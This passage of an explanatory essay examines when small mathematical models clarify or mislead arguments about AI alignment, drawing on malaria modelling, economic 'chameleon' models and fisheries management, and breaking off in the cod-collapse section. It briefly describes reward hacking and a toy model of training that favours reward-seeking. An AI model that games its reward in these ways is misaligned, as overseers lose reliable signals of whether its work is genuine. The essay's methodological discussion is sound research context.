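# When small mathematical models clarify arguments about AI alignment, and when they mislead

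## What a small dynamical model is and what it can show

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems use their abilities in line with human intentions and values. Whose intentions and values these are depends on the context. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions developers, users, particular communities and society as a whole. Developers shape much of a modern system's behaviour through reinforcement learning. The system produces an output, a scoring procedure gives it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical proof is correct. Either way, it usually stands in for something else. For example, user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and unit tests stand in for working code (Rogero, 2026, *The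 State of Reward Hacking in AI*). Systems learn to score well in ways that nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking.

Even developers often find it hard to predict how a trained system will behave, and many of the failures that worry alignment researchers would occur in systems that do not exist yet. So researchers often base their arguments on very small mathematical models, such as an equation for how alignment changes over time, a matrix of influences between people and an AI, or a game between two developers. Many of these are dynamical models, which specify how fast quantities change, given their current values.

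### Toy models, embedded and autonomous

A toy model is a mathematical model deliberately kept simple enough for one person to understand completely. In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, the philosophers Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) describe such models as strongly idealised, limited to a few causal factors, and about a phenomenon in the world (the target system) rather than a set of data. Idealisation makes a model literally false of its target, either by leaving something out, such as the colour of a pendulum, or by distorting something, as when an economist assumes that people are perfectly rational.

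No sharp line separates toy models from other models. Reutlinger and colleagues contrast toy models with the sociologist Peter Hedström's model of unemployment among young adults in Stockholm, which simulates 87,924 people whose ages, marital status and work histories match demographic data. It is more realistic than any toy model, but too complex for anyone to grasp as a whole. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) places toy models between simulations too opaque to follow and thought experiments that lack a working mechanism.

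Reutlinger and colleagues divide toy models into two classes. An embedded toy model is a model of a well-confirmed theory. Their example is a model of the Sun and a single planet, in which Newton's laws of motion and gravity give an elliptical orbit with the Sun at one focus. The model ignores the other planets, but one can use the same laws to add them and calculate how much they shift the orbit.

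A confirmed theory can also show where an idealisation is safe. Physics students learn to treat a charged plate as an infinite sheet, whose electric field does not weaken with distance. *Using math in physics* (Redish, 2020) shows how to add up the contributions of the charge ring by ring, using the ordinary law for the force between charges. The distant rings hardly matter, so the idealisation works as long as the edges of the plate are at least about 20 times as far away as the plate itself. At a point one centimetre above the plate, the edges must be at least about 20 centimetres away.

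An autonomous toy model is not based on any such theory. The standard example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Agents of two colours start at random positions on a grid. Each moves to an empty spot if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours share its colour. After a few rounds the agents have sorted into blocks of one colour, although every agent would have accepted a mixed neighbourhood. The model assumes that agents know the colours of all their neighbours, that they can always move, and that income and education make no difference. Someone who wants to add income has to guess at a rule and compare the result with data, because there is no general law of residential choice to derive the rule from.

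Most models in alignment are not derived from an underlying theory of how neural networks learn. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is emerging, and they point to simplified networks whose learning mathematicians can already solve exactly. They also concede that no unified framework yet explains why or how networks learn, and they list rigorous foundations for AI safety among the things a mature theory should supply. The rule that updates a network's weights (the adjustable numbers that fix its behaviour) is fully known, and anyone running the training can record every weight, but the process is so complex that nobody can yet derive an equation for "alignment" or "trust" from that rule. Modellers therefore choose such variables, and the equations that connect them, by judgement. *Physics of RL*, a recent toy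 model of when training favours reward-seeking (reasoning about what will be rewarded and acting on that), is closer to the training process than most, but the initial probability of such reasoning is still a number the modeller varies.

### One quantity and a threshold

A small dynamical model might describe a quantity x that grows at rate b and decays at rate d, such as the number of infected people or the number of copies of some behaviour in a population of AI agents.

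rate of change of x = b·x − d·x = (b − d)·x

A fixed point is a state at which a dynamical model stops changing. In this equation, the only fixed point is x = 0, unless b and d are equal. A fixed point is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a kitchen counter, which a cup of tea warms and a cold drink cools, but which returns to room temperature once the cup is gone. Zero is stable when b is smaller than d, because any small amount of x dies away, and unstable when b is larger than d, because any small amount grows.

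The point b = d is a threshold, a parameter value at which the behaviour changes in kind. A small change in the parameter across it can have a large effect. If d is 0.20 per day and b is 0.21, x grows by about 1% a day and after a year is 38 times its starting size. If b is 0.19 instead, x shrinks by about 1% a day and after a year is one thirty-eighth of its starting size.

The same threshold is also commonly written as a ratio. Each unit of x lasts 1/d days on average and produces b new units a day, so it produces an average of b/d new units over its lifetime. The process feeds itself when this ratio, called the reproduction number, is above 1. In epidemiology, the reproduction number is the average number of people one infectious person infects when everyone else is susceptible. *Modelling the Impact of Vaccination and Other Intervention Strategies*, a study of tuberculosis in Thailand,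 uses this definition.

Growth in this equation never ends, which cannot be true of an epidemic. *Estimating the distribution of time to extinction of infectious diseases* uses the simplest fix, a model in which new infections slow down as susceptible people run out and people who recover can catch the disease again. While cases are few, the slowdown is negligible and the model reduces to the simple one above. With b at 0.3 and d at 0.2, the reproduction number is 1.5 and infections level off when one third of the population is infected. At that level only two thirds of contacts can lead to a new case, so each infected person causes 0.2 infections a day, which equals the rate of recovery. This new fixed point is stable, and every starting state with anyone infected leads to it. Those starting states are its basin of attraction.

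A stable state in this sense can be a bad one, such as a disease permanently infecting a third of the population. The same is true in alignment models. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) has an equation in which human verification pushes alignment up towards 1 and drift pulls it down towards 0. Whenever there is some verification, alignment settles at a stable fixed point, equal to verification effort divided by the sum of effort and drift. If drift is nine times as strong as effort, alignment settles at 0.1. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) proves that its model of AI and a social network is stable for all positive parameter values and that the stable states include a collapse of norms, and it concludes that stability is not always desirable.

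### Two quantities that feed each other

Now let there be two quantities, x and y. Each decays at rate 1 if left alone, and each increases the other with strength k.

rate of change of x = −x + k·y

rate of change of y = −y + k·x

Each quantity depends on the other, so it is hard to see from these equations what will happen, but adding and subtracting them helps. The sum x + y changes at the rate (−1 + k) times itself, and the difference x − y changes at the rate (−1 − k) times itself. Each of these two patterns behaves like the single quantity in the previous model. The numbers −1 + k and −1 − k are the system's eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the rate at which one pattern of small disturbance grows, if it is positive, or dies out, if it is negative.

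When k is positive, the difference shrinks toward zero, so x and y approach each other. The sum shrinks toward zero if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. If x starts at 1 and y at 0, then after ten units of time both are below 0.004 with k at 0.5. With k at 1.2, both are at about 3.7 and rising, although neither could have grown by itself.

The reproduction number gives the same answer. One unit of x lasts for one unit of time on average and in that time produces k units of y, each of which produces k units of x. The process therefore grows when k is above 1.

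UCSD's lecture slides *Nonlinear Dynamics of Neural Firing* use the table of coefficients to derive a general formula for the eigenvalues of any model with two quantities. If the eigenvalues are complex, the system oscillates, and the sign of the real part determines whether the oscillations grow or decay. A fixed point is stable if all the real parts are negative and unstable if any is positive. These results concern small disturbances. An eigenvalue of 0.2 implies that the system will leave the fixed point, but where it goes afterwards depends on terms that matter only when x and y are large, and this model has none.

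*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to people and AI systems that learn from one another's stated beliefs. Each entry in its matrix is the weight one participant gives to another. The model moves in steps, so an eigenvalue acts as a multiplier at each step and the threshold is 1 instead of 0. If the largest eigenvalue is above 1, participants repeatedly count the same evidence as it circulates, and at least one of them is certain never to settle on the truth. For one AI that exchanges beliefs with 100 people, the largest eigenvalue is the square root of 100 × (the weight people give the AI) × (the weight the AI gives each person). If both weights are 0.1, the result is exactly 1, so the loop amplifies itself when both weights are slightly higher, even though each side still discounts the other's beliefs almost tenfold.

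### Payoffs and equilibrium

Other small models describe choices. A game assigns each player a number, the payoff, for each combination of choices. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each decide whether to test a system thoroughly before release. The payoffs are invented, and A's comes first in each cell.

| | B tests | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A skips testing** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

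If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by skipping. A does better by skipping in both cases, and so does B. They therefore both skip and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had tested. Both skipping is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

If the payoff for skipping while the other tests falls from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because a regulator fines the developer, "test, test" also becomes a Nash equilibrium, since 3 is more than 2.5. "Skip, skip" remains one, and which of the two the developers reach depends on what they expect of each other. A developer expects to do better by testing if it thinks the chance that the other will test is above two thirds. If the developers repeatedly adjust their choices to these expectations, the game becomes a dynamical model with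 two stable fixed points, each with its own basin of attraction. The second stable point appears when the payoff for skipping while the other tests drops below 3. Game theory cannot determine whether the real payoff is above or below 3, or whether developers choose in this way at all.

### What a result can support

Models like these can support three different claims: that something is possible, that it follows if certain conditions hold, and that it will happen.

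A possibility claim needs only one working example. Schelling's grid refutes the view that segregation must come from strong prejudice, but it does not show what caused segregation in Chicago. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering fields from physics to sociology, notes that scientists usually introduce a toy model to find out what is possible. Reutlinger and colleagues say that a model of this kind gives "how-possibly" understanding, whereas embedded models can give "how-actually" understanding. They claim only that some important autonomous models are limited to showing what is possible, not that all are.

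A conditional claim is more general. In the model with two quantities, growth follows whenever k is above 1, whatever x and y stand for. This follows from algebra, so no experiment on an AI system could refute it, though an experiment could show that the equations do not describe the system. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026), which models public trust and social disruption, makes only conditional claims. One of its results is that a system with high public trust can still be fragile, and it presents its results as implications of the model, not as empirical findings. It also notes that its equations cannot rank AI deployments by fairness, because fairness is not a variable in them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* is conditional too, because other forces pull people and AI away from lock-in, and the paper acknowledges that how these forces interact with the feedback loop is an open question.

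To claim that something will happen, one needs evidence from outside the model. The model's conditions must hold in the target system, someone must measure the deciding number well enough to know which side of the threshold it is on, and the factors the modeller left out must not reverse the result. Even this evidence may not be enough. If the infection with a reproduction number of 1.5 starts from a single case, the equation, which describes averages, predicts growth. But that person may recover before infecting anyone, and if recoveries and infections happen at random at the stated rates, the outbreak dies out by chance two times in three.

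Many disputes about small models begin when someone reads a claim that something could happen as a forecast that it will. A researcher publishes the first payoff table to show that two developers could both skip testing even though both would be better off if they tested. A reader takes this as a prediction that developers will skip testing, and a critic dismisses the model because real developers do test their systems. The critic's evidence counts against the prediction, which the researcher never made, but not against the possibility. The researcher can make the same mistake by defending the prediction on the grounds that nobody has found an error in the mathematics.

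## The case for small models

Defenders of small models argue that nobody can reason about the future of a complicated system without a model of some kind. The social scientist Joshua Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, points out that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already running a model in their head. Its assumptions are hidden, nobody has checked that they are consistent, and nobody knows what else follows from them. When critics ask whether he can validate his model, Epstein asks the same about the ones in their heads. Once someone writes the assumptions down as equations, other people can change one and see whether the conclusion still holds.

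Verbal theories are also vague. Smaldino argues in *Models Are Stupid, and We Need More of Them* (2017) that most verbal theories fit many different accounts of what a system's parts are and how they interact. Researchers can keep collecting data that support such a theory without making it more precise. For example, "People and AI systems reinforce each other's errors" fits the earlier model with two quantities both when k is 0.5 and the errors die out and when k is 1.2 and they grow. A formal model looks stupid by comparison because anyone can see what it leaves out, which Smaldino considers an advantage.

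Ronald Ross, the British doctor who showed in 1897 that mosquitoes transmit malaria, made an argument in 1902 that relied on a hidden assumption. *Ross, Macdonald, and a Theory for the Dynamics and Control* (Smith, Battle and colleagues, 2012), a history of malaria models, quotes it. He reasoned that if a town halved its mosquitoes, people would get half as many bites, so half as many would become infected. The remaining mosquitoes would then find fewer infected people to bite, so fewer mosquitoes would carry the parasite. Ross guessed that the number of infected people would fall to a quarter.

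Ross followed the loop only once, but fewer infected mosquitoes mean fewer infected people, who infect fewer mosquitoes, and so on. In the simple infection equation of the previous section, the infected share settles at 1 − 1/R, where R is the reproduction number. Suppose that halving the mosquitoes halves R. The disease then disappears if R starts at 1.5, but the infected share falls only from 95% to 90% if R starts at 20. Ross's answer of a quarter is right only if R starts at about 2.3.

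### Ingredients and measurements

A small model can also show how little an effect requires. If a modeller removes an ingredient and the effect remains, that ingredient was not necessary. Schelling's grid model produced segregation without strong prejudice or differences in income.

Researchers can also use models to decide what to measure. Epstein's example is James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, from which physicists deduced that radio waves exist before anyone had looked for them. He lists sixteen reasons other than prediction for building a model, and insists that explaining is different from predicting. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes, although geologists cannot use it to predict when and where the next one will strike. But a model that makes no forecasts still needs other evidence, and geologists have it for plate tectonics, including direct measurements of the plates'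 movement.

### When detail washes out

The most ambitious defence of small models is that in some systems most of the detail makes no difference. The standard example is the Ising model of magnetism. Each atom sits at a point on a grid and is either "up" or "down". It tends to line up with its immediate neighbours, while heat disturbs it at random. Only below a critical temperature do most of the atoms line up and make the material magnetic.

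Real magnets are far more complicated than the Ising model, yet close to the critical temperature, the magnetism of many materials fades along a curve whose shape depends on very little besides the number of dimensions. As a liquid and its vapour approach the temperature at which they become indistinguishable, the difference in their densities shrinks in the same way as the magnetism of a three-dimensional Ising model. Physicists call this shared behaviour universality. It arises because atoms near the critical temperature fluctuate together over regions much larger than the distance between neighbours, so local detail averages out. *Emergence* treats the Ising model as the emblematic toy model.

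Some AI researchers hope for something similar. Ziming Liu's *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026) uses the Ising model to recommend toy models to neural network researchers. *Physics of RL*, which contains the reward-seeking model, expresses hope for an exact science of alignment.

Even in the Ising model, only some results are independent of detail. In two dimensions, a square grid and a triangular grid give curves of the same shape near the critical temperature. But for the same strength of interaction, the critical temperature is about 60% higher on the triangular grid, where each atom has six neighbours instead of four. Arguments about alignment often depend on which side of a threshold a system is on, and details can change where that threshold is. Physicists can derive which details matter from statistical mechanics, the established theory behind the Ising model, but alignment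 researchers have no such theory yet.

Liu discusses the common objection that what works in a toy model may fail in a real one, or work there for a different reason. Liu proposes building a series of intermediate models between the two, changing one feature at a time. If the toy and the real system behave differently, the behavior must change somewhere in the series, and finding out where is informative. In one project that Liu supervised, a student had found a curious effect in an image-generating network and reproduced it in a tiny network with two-dimensional data, but could not tell whether the cause was the same. As an intermediate step, Liu suggested keeping the large network and training it on only ten images. This method works well for systems that researchers can train and take apart. It helps much less with models of how whole societies will respond to AI, or of systems that nobody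 has built.

### Ross's threshold and Macdonald's formula

Malaria is a good test of these arguments, because small models of it influenced a worldwide campaign and researchers later checked them in the field. In 1899 Ross said that eliminating malaria from a place meant exterminating the mosquito species that carry it. He changed his mind after writing down equations. His first model of transmission, published in 1908 after a visit to Mauritius, has a critical number of mosquitoes per person. Below that number, each case of malaria leads to fewer than one new case, so the disease dies out even though mosquitoes remain. According to *The role of mathematical modelling in guiding the science and economics of malaria elimination*, malaria control planners largely ignored this work at the time, but Ross's conclusions later proved correct.

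Ross had no good way to measure how much mosquitoes contribute to transmission. In the 1950s George Macdonald, the director of the Ross Institute, collected half a century of field data on how long mosquitoes live and how often they bite. He combined these quantities in a formula for the reproduction number of malaria:

R₀ = m a² b pⁿ / (−r ln p)

- m is the number of mosquitoes per person.
- a is the number of times a mosquito bites a person per day.
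- b is the proportion of bites by infectious mosquitoes that infect the person bitten.
- p is the probability that a mosquito survives a day.
- n is the number of days the parasite needs to develop inside the mosquito before it can infect anyone.
- r is the daily rate at which people recover, so that an infected person remains infectious for 1/r days on average.
- ln is the natural logarithm, and −ln p is the mosquito's death rate.

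The formula comes from tracing the infection from one infected person, whom mosquitoes bite m × a times a day for 1/r days. It assumes that each of these mosquitoes picks up the parasite. Each has a probability pⁿ of surviving the n days until it becomes infectious. A mosquito that survives lives for another 1/(−ln p) days on average, bites people a times a day, and infects a proportion b of them. Multiplying these quantities gives R₀. The biting rate appears twice because a mosquito has to bite one person to pick up the parasite and another to pass it on.

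If n is 10 and p is 0.95, about 60% of mosquitoes survive the ten days, and the survivors live another 19 or 20 days on average. If p is 0.85, only about 20% survive, and they live another six days. R₀ therefore falls by a factor of nearly ten, whereas halving the number of mosquitoes only halves it.

The real advantage is even larger. If the same number of mosquitoes hatch each day but die sooner, fewer are alive at any time, so m falls too. With this effect included, reducing p from 0.95 to 0.85 divides R₀ by about 30. According to Smith and colleagues, transmission generally varies roughly with the cube of mosquito lifespan, whereas in Macdonald's original version it varied roughly with the square.

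This was a strong argument for DDT, an insecticide that people could spray on the inside walls of houses once or twice a year to kill the adult mosquitoes that rested there. But the formula leaves out the cost of each method, and Smith and colleagues note that killing larvae could be highly cost-effective in some places.

Macdonald's work also led to new measurements that made it possible to test the theory. Entomologists began to estimate mosquito lifespans from the proportion of females that had already laid eggs. World Health Organization researchers defined vectorial capacity, the number of infectious bites that would eventually result from all the mosquitoes that bite one infectious person in one day.

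### The eradication campaign

The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, approved the Global Malaria Eradication Programme in 1955. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) describes Macdonald's model as further support for a decision that already had supporters. National DDT programmes had interrupted transmission, and advocates wanted to act before DDT stopped working, because mosquitoes in Greece had become resistant to it by 1951. Macdonald was also rapporteur for the WHO report that divided the campaign into four phases. *A Research Agenda for Malaria Eradication* concludes that modelling informed the design of only the "attack phase", when teams sprayed houses, and that its overall role was limited.

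Campaign planners stopped draining breeding sites and preventing mosquito bites, and at first they considered even antimalarial drugs redundant. They also assumed they needed no further research. Macdonald's formula gave them no reason to drop other methods. Its terms multiply, so a tenfold reduction from killing mosquitoes and a fivefold reduction from another measure combine to make a fiftyfold reduction. Ross had recommended combining methods decades earlier.

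According to *The Global Health System*, the campaign had considerable success in 25 countries, mostly islands, relatively rich countries, and a few poor ones with good health services and seasonal malaria. The campaign left out much of sub-Saharan Africa from the start. In 1963 the United States stopped its contributions, which had made up more than 85% of WHO's special malaria fund. Malaria returned to Sri Lanka in an epidemic in 1968 and 1969. The World Health Assembly accepted in 1969 that some countries could not eradicate the disease in the short term.

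The model is hard to grade on this record. Smith and colleagues blame the failure directly on the collapse in funding, and also criticise the campaign's rigid design and lack of research, none of which is a mistake in the equation. But the successes don't cleanly confirm it either. Nájera and colleagues point out that most of the reduction in malaria's range was in areas that already had effective control programmes, and *A sticky situation* notes that economic development at the same time may also have contributed.

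### The Garki project

WHO and the Nigerian government ran a much better test from 1969 to 1976 in Garki, a district in the savanna of northern Nigeria. *The Garki Project* (Molineaux and Gramiccia, 1980) reports the results. An earlier trial nearby, at Kankiya, had combined DDT with mass drug treatment but had not controlled malaria transmission, and its results differed considerably from a model's predictions. The Garki team wanted to find out why such efforts failed, so they used more expensive methods and closer supervision than an ordinary programme could afford.

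They collected baseline data for about 18 months and then treated three areas from April 1972 to October 1973. They sprayed houses in all three with propoxur, a powerful insecticide, every two months before and during the wet season, and in two of the areas they also gave people antimalarial drugs. They followed about 1,000 people in each of eight groups of villages, two groups for each treatment and two left untreated for comparison. The last column below concerns *Plasmodium falciparum*, the most dangerous malaria parasite.

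| Treatment | Villages treated | People | Share of people with parasites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spraying alone | 104 | 32,828 | Fell by about a quarter on average |
| Spraying, and drugs every 10 weeks | 54 | 14,129 | Fell considerably, but rose to 30% in the second wet season |
| Spraying, and drugs every 2 weeks in the wet season (every 10 weeks when it was dry) | 6 | 1,810 | Fell to between 1% and 5%, depending on the season |

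None of the treatments stopped transmission for long, even though the most intensive drug programme reached 85% of people in each round. Spraying reduced vectorial capacity by about 90%, but it had started at about a thousand times the level needed to sustain malaria, so it was still about a hundred times that level after spraying.

The team could rule out several explanations. They had sprayed nearly every building, the insecticide still killed mosquitoes more than a year after the last round, and mosquitoes and people arriving from unsprayed villages made little difference. The main problem, apart from the very high initial transmission, was that some mosquitoes rested outdoors and never touched a sprayed wall. Cytogenetic studies suggested that this behaviour was partly inherited. Similarly, the drug programme kept missing the same people.

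Macdonald's formula uses a single survival probability, p, for all mosquitoes, which can be very misleading. Suppose, as an invented example, that p is 0.95 before spraying. Afterwards, a fifth of the mosquitoes alive at any time rest outdoors and still have a p of 0.95, while the rest have a p of 0.5. The average is 0.59. With n at 10 and the number of mosquitoes unchanged, putting that average into the formula gives an R₀ more than a thousand times smaller than before spraying. Calculating the two groups separately and then combining them gives an R₀ only five times smaller, because the outdoor mosquitoes go on transmitting as before. Molineaux and Gramiccia warn that the usual calculation, which assumes uniform exposure, overstates the effect of spraying.

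The formula also leaves out immunity, which people in Garki acquired through repeated infection. The project's researchers built a larger model that includes it. They fitted this model to one year of data from two villages, then compared its output with three years of observations in Garki and with a separate spraying trial in Kisumu, Kenya. The fit was mostly good.

The two models have fairly similar thresholds. In the units the team used, malaria dies out below a vectorial capacity of 0.0125 in Macdonald's model and 0.022 in the new one. As vectorial capacity increases above the threshold, the share of people infected rises quickly to 100% in Macdonald's model, while in the new model the share with detectable parasites rises more slowly and levels off at about 60%. Halving that share in the village of Sugungum, where vectorial capacity averaged about 8, would have required reducing vectorial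 capacity more than 170-fold, but propoxur reduced it only about tenfold.

Ross and Macdonald were therefore right that a threshold exists, and Macdonald's estimate of its position was reasonable. But health officials in Garki needed to know how much good an affordable programme would do in a place far above the threshold, which depends on details that the simpler model omits. Molineaux and Gramiccia recommended against routine spraying in the rural savanna and proposed making chloroquine available in every village to treat fevers. They regarded even their own model mainly as a way to compare programmes, since nobody could predict how mosquito numbers would change naturally or exactly how well a team would spray.

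Nigeria now uses models in much this way. *Application of mathematical modelling to inform national malaria intervention planning in Nigeria* describes 774 models, one for each local government area, that planners used in 2020 to compare packages of malaria measures. The results helped the country get funding to extend seasonal preventive drugs for children from 80 areas to 310. In the models, insecticide-treated bed nets had only a limited effect, partly because of insecticide resistance and mosquitoes that bite outdoors.

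## The case against small models

Researchers could check Macdonald's malaria formula because its terms stand for things they could count, such as mosquitoes and bites. Many small models can't be checked this way. Critics worry that modellers build their conclusions into the assumptions, and that the mathematics then makes those conclusions seem better supported than they are. They also worry that a model simple enough to solve may leave out the danger people want to study.

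### Chameleons

A skilled modeller who wants a particular result can usually find assumptions that produce it. In the payoff table for two AI developers, lowering one invented number from 4 to 2.5 made careful testing an equilibrium. In *Chameleons* (2020), Pfleiderer, a finance professor at Stanford University, calls a model a chameleon if its assumptions have dubious connections to the real world but people still apply its conclusions there without enough criticism.

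Pfleiderer's *Camaleones* (2014), a Spanish translation of an earlier version of the essay, describes how a chameleon develops. An economist publishes a model that derives a conclusion from a set of assumptions. Other people cite the conclusion without the assumptions. When someone objects to the assumptions, they reply that all models have unrealistic ones, or that the conclusion stands until someone refutes it with data. They treat the model as knowledge about the world in policy arguments, but fall back on calling it a mere exercise when it is criticised.

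One of Pfleiderer's examples is a 2012 paper by Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz on why high leverage is optimal for banks. A highly leveraged bank gets most of its funds from depositors and other lenders, and little from shareholders. In the paper's main model, the bank's assets carry no risk, and there are no taxes, no deposit insurance and no conflicts between managers and owners. The quantity to be maximised rises linearly with the share of assets funded by deposits, so the best share must be 100%. *The Economist* reported in 2013 that the two economists had shown that banks do better with high leverage. Pfleiderer responds with a parody paper that leaves out liver disease and drunk driving and concludes that people should drink alcohol throughout their waking hours.

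Pfleiderer wants people to compare a model's assumptions with what they already know about the world before they apply it. He tries this on a theory by Douglas Diamond and Raghuram Rajan, in which fragile funding stops bank managers from threatening to quit collecting the bank's loans unless investors pay them more. If depositors can withdraw their money at any time, first come, first served, such a threat would start a run on the bank. Diamond and Rajan did not claim that this applies directly to real banks, but Pfleiderer has often heard people cite their theory as a reason not to make banks rely more on shareholders' money. In 2012 JPMorgan lost $6.2 billion on one trader's positions, and no run followed. Its chief executive could therefore have demanded a bonus of the same size without causing a run, so something else must stop executives from making such demands.

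The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that people should judge a model by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. Pfleiderer answers that if enough models compete, some absurd ones will predict well by luck, perhaps including one that forecasts inflation from the height of the previous year's Oscar-winning actors. In *Chameleon models in economics*, Hatcher and Minford (2023) disagree with his view that models should be filtered in advance, and recommend rigorously testing the suspicious ones instead. That is good advice where a decisive test exists, but Pfleiderer thinks such tests are rare in economics, and they are rarer still for arguments about AI systems that nobody has built.

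His complaint is about how people use models. It is not a reason to prefer large models, where it is harder to tell how much of the result depends on a dubious assumption.

### What rigour guarantees

Rigorous mathematics guarantees that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and in some fields this guarantee carries great prestige. In her Oxford lecture *Is Economics Queen of the Social Sciences?*, Cartwright (2025) quotes a description of the rules economists have to follow. Under these rules, they should derive people's behaviour from a strict theory of maximisation, and colleagues will dismiss an argument from examples as anecdotal.

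The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright does not object to models merely because their assumptions are unrealistic. Her paper *The vanity of rigour in economics* (2009) defends economists against that objection and compares their models to Galileo's experiments. Galileo rolled balls down smooth slopes to study the effect of gravity with little friction. Few real slopes are that smooth, but gravity acts the same way on rough ones, so what he learned is useful there too.

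Cartwright argues that economics has few general principles, and that they are too weak to yield interesting results alone. Modellers therefore add details, such as how many generations are alive at once or what each person knows, until they can derive something. Unlike the assumption that a slope is smooth, which removes friction to isolate the effect of gravity, these details do not isolate a cause, and the result may hold only where the details are true.

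The earlier model of two quantities that feed each other makes both kinds of assumption. It leaves out every other influence on x and y, which isolates the feedback. It also assumes that the effect of each on the other stays proportional however large they become, which makes the equations easy to solve but is the only reason growth never stops. A researcher who used the model to argue that feedback between people and AI can start from almost nothing would be relying on the first assumption, while an argument that the feedback will never level off would rely on the second, which was made for convenience.

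### Model-land

*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) is about forecasting with computer simulations, but much of its criticism also applies to small models. The paper's "model-land" is an imaginary world in which researchers compare models only with other models and know every imperfection in them. Working there is comfortable because all the quantities are well defined and the theorems hold.

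Language makes it easy to confuse a model with the world. Thompson and Smith point out that researchers often use the same words for a simulated energy price and a real one. Anyone can look up the real price and notice a difference. Nobody can do the same for a variable that a modeller has named "alignment" or "trust", because researchers have no agreed way to measure alignment or trust in the real world.

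A model also cannot predict events that it has no mechanism to produce. Thompson and Smith call these events Big Surprises. Before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, many central banks used models of the economy that had no financial sector. A banking collapse could not happen in those models, so adjusting their parameters would not have revealed the risk. Adding the missing mechanism after each surprise does not solve the problem, because the next surprise may come from another mechanism that the model lacks.

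How much this matters depends on whether forecasters can learn from their mistakes. Thompson and Smith call a task weather-like if the same model makes many forecasts and people soon see how each turned out. In a climate-like task, the outcome comes too late to learn from, or the question arises only once. For example, before the first nuclear test, physicists had to calculate whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and they had no earlier cases to check against.

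In a weather-like task, the way out of model-land is to keep forecasting new data and recording how accurate the forecasts are. In a climate-like task, Thompson and Smith recommend that experts state how far they think reality might depart from the model. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did this in 2013 for global temperature in 2100. Its experts judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling within the range that contained 90% of the climate models' results. This raised the probability of a temperature outside the range from 10% to about 33%, a larger change than years of refining the models might produce.

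Arguments about alignment include both sorts of task. Developers train AI systems again and again, so researchers could use a model of how some behaviour spreads during training to make forecasts and check them within weeks. They cannot build up a record of checked forecasts for a model of how a society loses control of its AI systems. Thompson and Smith do not think more detail would help much in a case like this. They expect a model's limits to be clearest when it is moderately complex, and note that even a slight error in a model's equations can eventually ruin its forecasts.

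### Schaefer's equation

Fisheries are a good place to test these criticisms, because officials have used a very small model there to decide how many fish people may catch. Milner Schaefer, an American fisheries scientist, published it in 1954:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − H

N is the size of the fish stock and dN/dt is its rate of change. K is the size at which an unfished stock would stop growing, r is the growth rate when fish are few and have plenty of food, and H is the catch per year.

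Without fishing, yearly growth is rN(1 − N/K). This is zero when there are no fish and when N equals K. Between these points its graph is a symmetrical hump, so growth is fastest at N = K/2, where it equals r × K/2 × 1/2, or rK/4. This is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that the stock can replace every year.

Let r be 0.4 and K be 1,000, in thousands of tonnes. The maximum sustainable yield is then 100, from a stock of 500. If managers set a fixed quota of 100 and the stock is exactly 500, growth replaces the catch. A stock above 500 shrinks towards 500. But a stock of 450 grows by 0.4 × 450 × 0.55 = 99 a year, one less than the catch. As the stock shrinks, its growth falls further below the catch, until the stock is gone.

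The decline is hard to notice at first. In the equation, the stock takes 25 years to fall from 450 to 400, another 15 to reach 250, and five more to reach zero.

The outcome depends heavily on how managers set the catch. All the cases below start with the same stock of 450.

| Rule for the yearly catch | What happens to the stock |
|---|---|
| Fixed quota of 100 | Disappears after 45 years |
| Fixed quota of 90 | Grows and settles at about 658 |
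| 20% of the stock | Grows and settles at 500 |
| 20% of an estimate that is twice the true stock | Falls below 100 within 20 years and keeps shrinking |

With a quota of 90, the equation has a stable fixed point at about 658 and an unstable one at about 342. The stock recovers from any level above 342. As managers raise the quota, the two points move closer together, and they meet at 100. This is the largest sustainable quota, and no stock can survive a higher one. Anyone who studies the equation can see that the optimum leaves no margin for error, but a manager who took only the number rK/4 from it would miss this.

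Schaefer assumed that the catch depends on both the amount of fishing and the size of the stock, so boats catch less as fish become scarce. This corresponds to the third rule in the table rather than to a fixed quota, and under that rule the same target of 500 is stable.

Peter Larkin, a Canadian fisheries biologist, attacked the idea in 1977 in *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield*. Larkin objected more to what N leaves out than to the algebra. A fishery often takes fish from several breeding populations at once, and a catch that suits the average can wipe out the least productive ones. Heavy fishing also removes the older fish, and then a few bad breeding years in a row can do much more damage. Species eat one another and compete, so managers cannot get the maximum from all of them at once. The largest catch is also not the most profitable, because finding fish takes more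 work when there are fewer of them.

Maximum sustainable yield remained in use after it had been declared dead. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea made it a goal in 1982, qualified by economic and environmental factors. But the 1995 UN agreement on fish stocks that cross national boundaries treated the fishing rate that produces this yield as a limit for managers to stay below rather than a target.

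### The northern cod

The cod stock off Newfoundland and Labrador was once among the largest fish stocks in the world. Catches peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, mostly by foreign trawlers, and then fell steeply. Canada took control of the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast in 1977, and for some years the stock seemed to be recovering. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery because so few cod were left. About 30,000 people lost their work.

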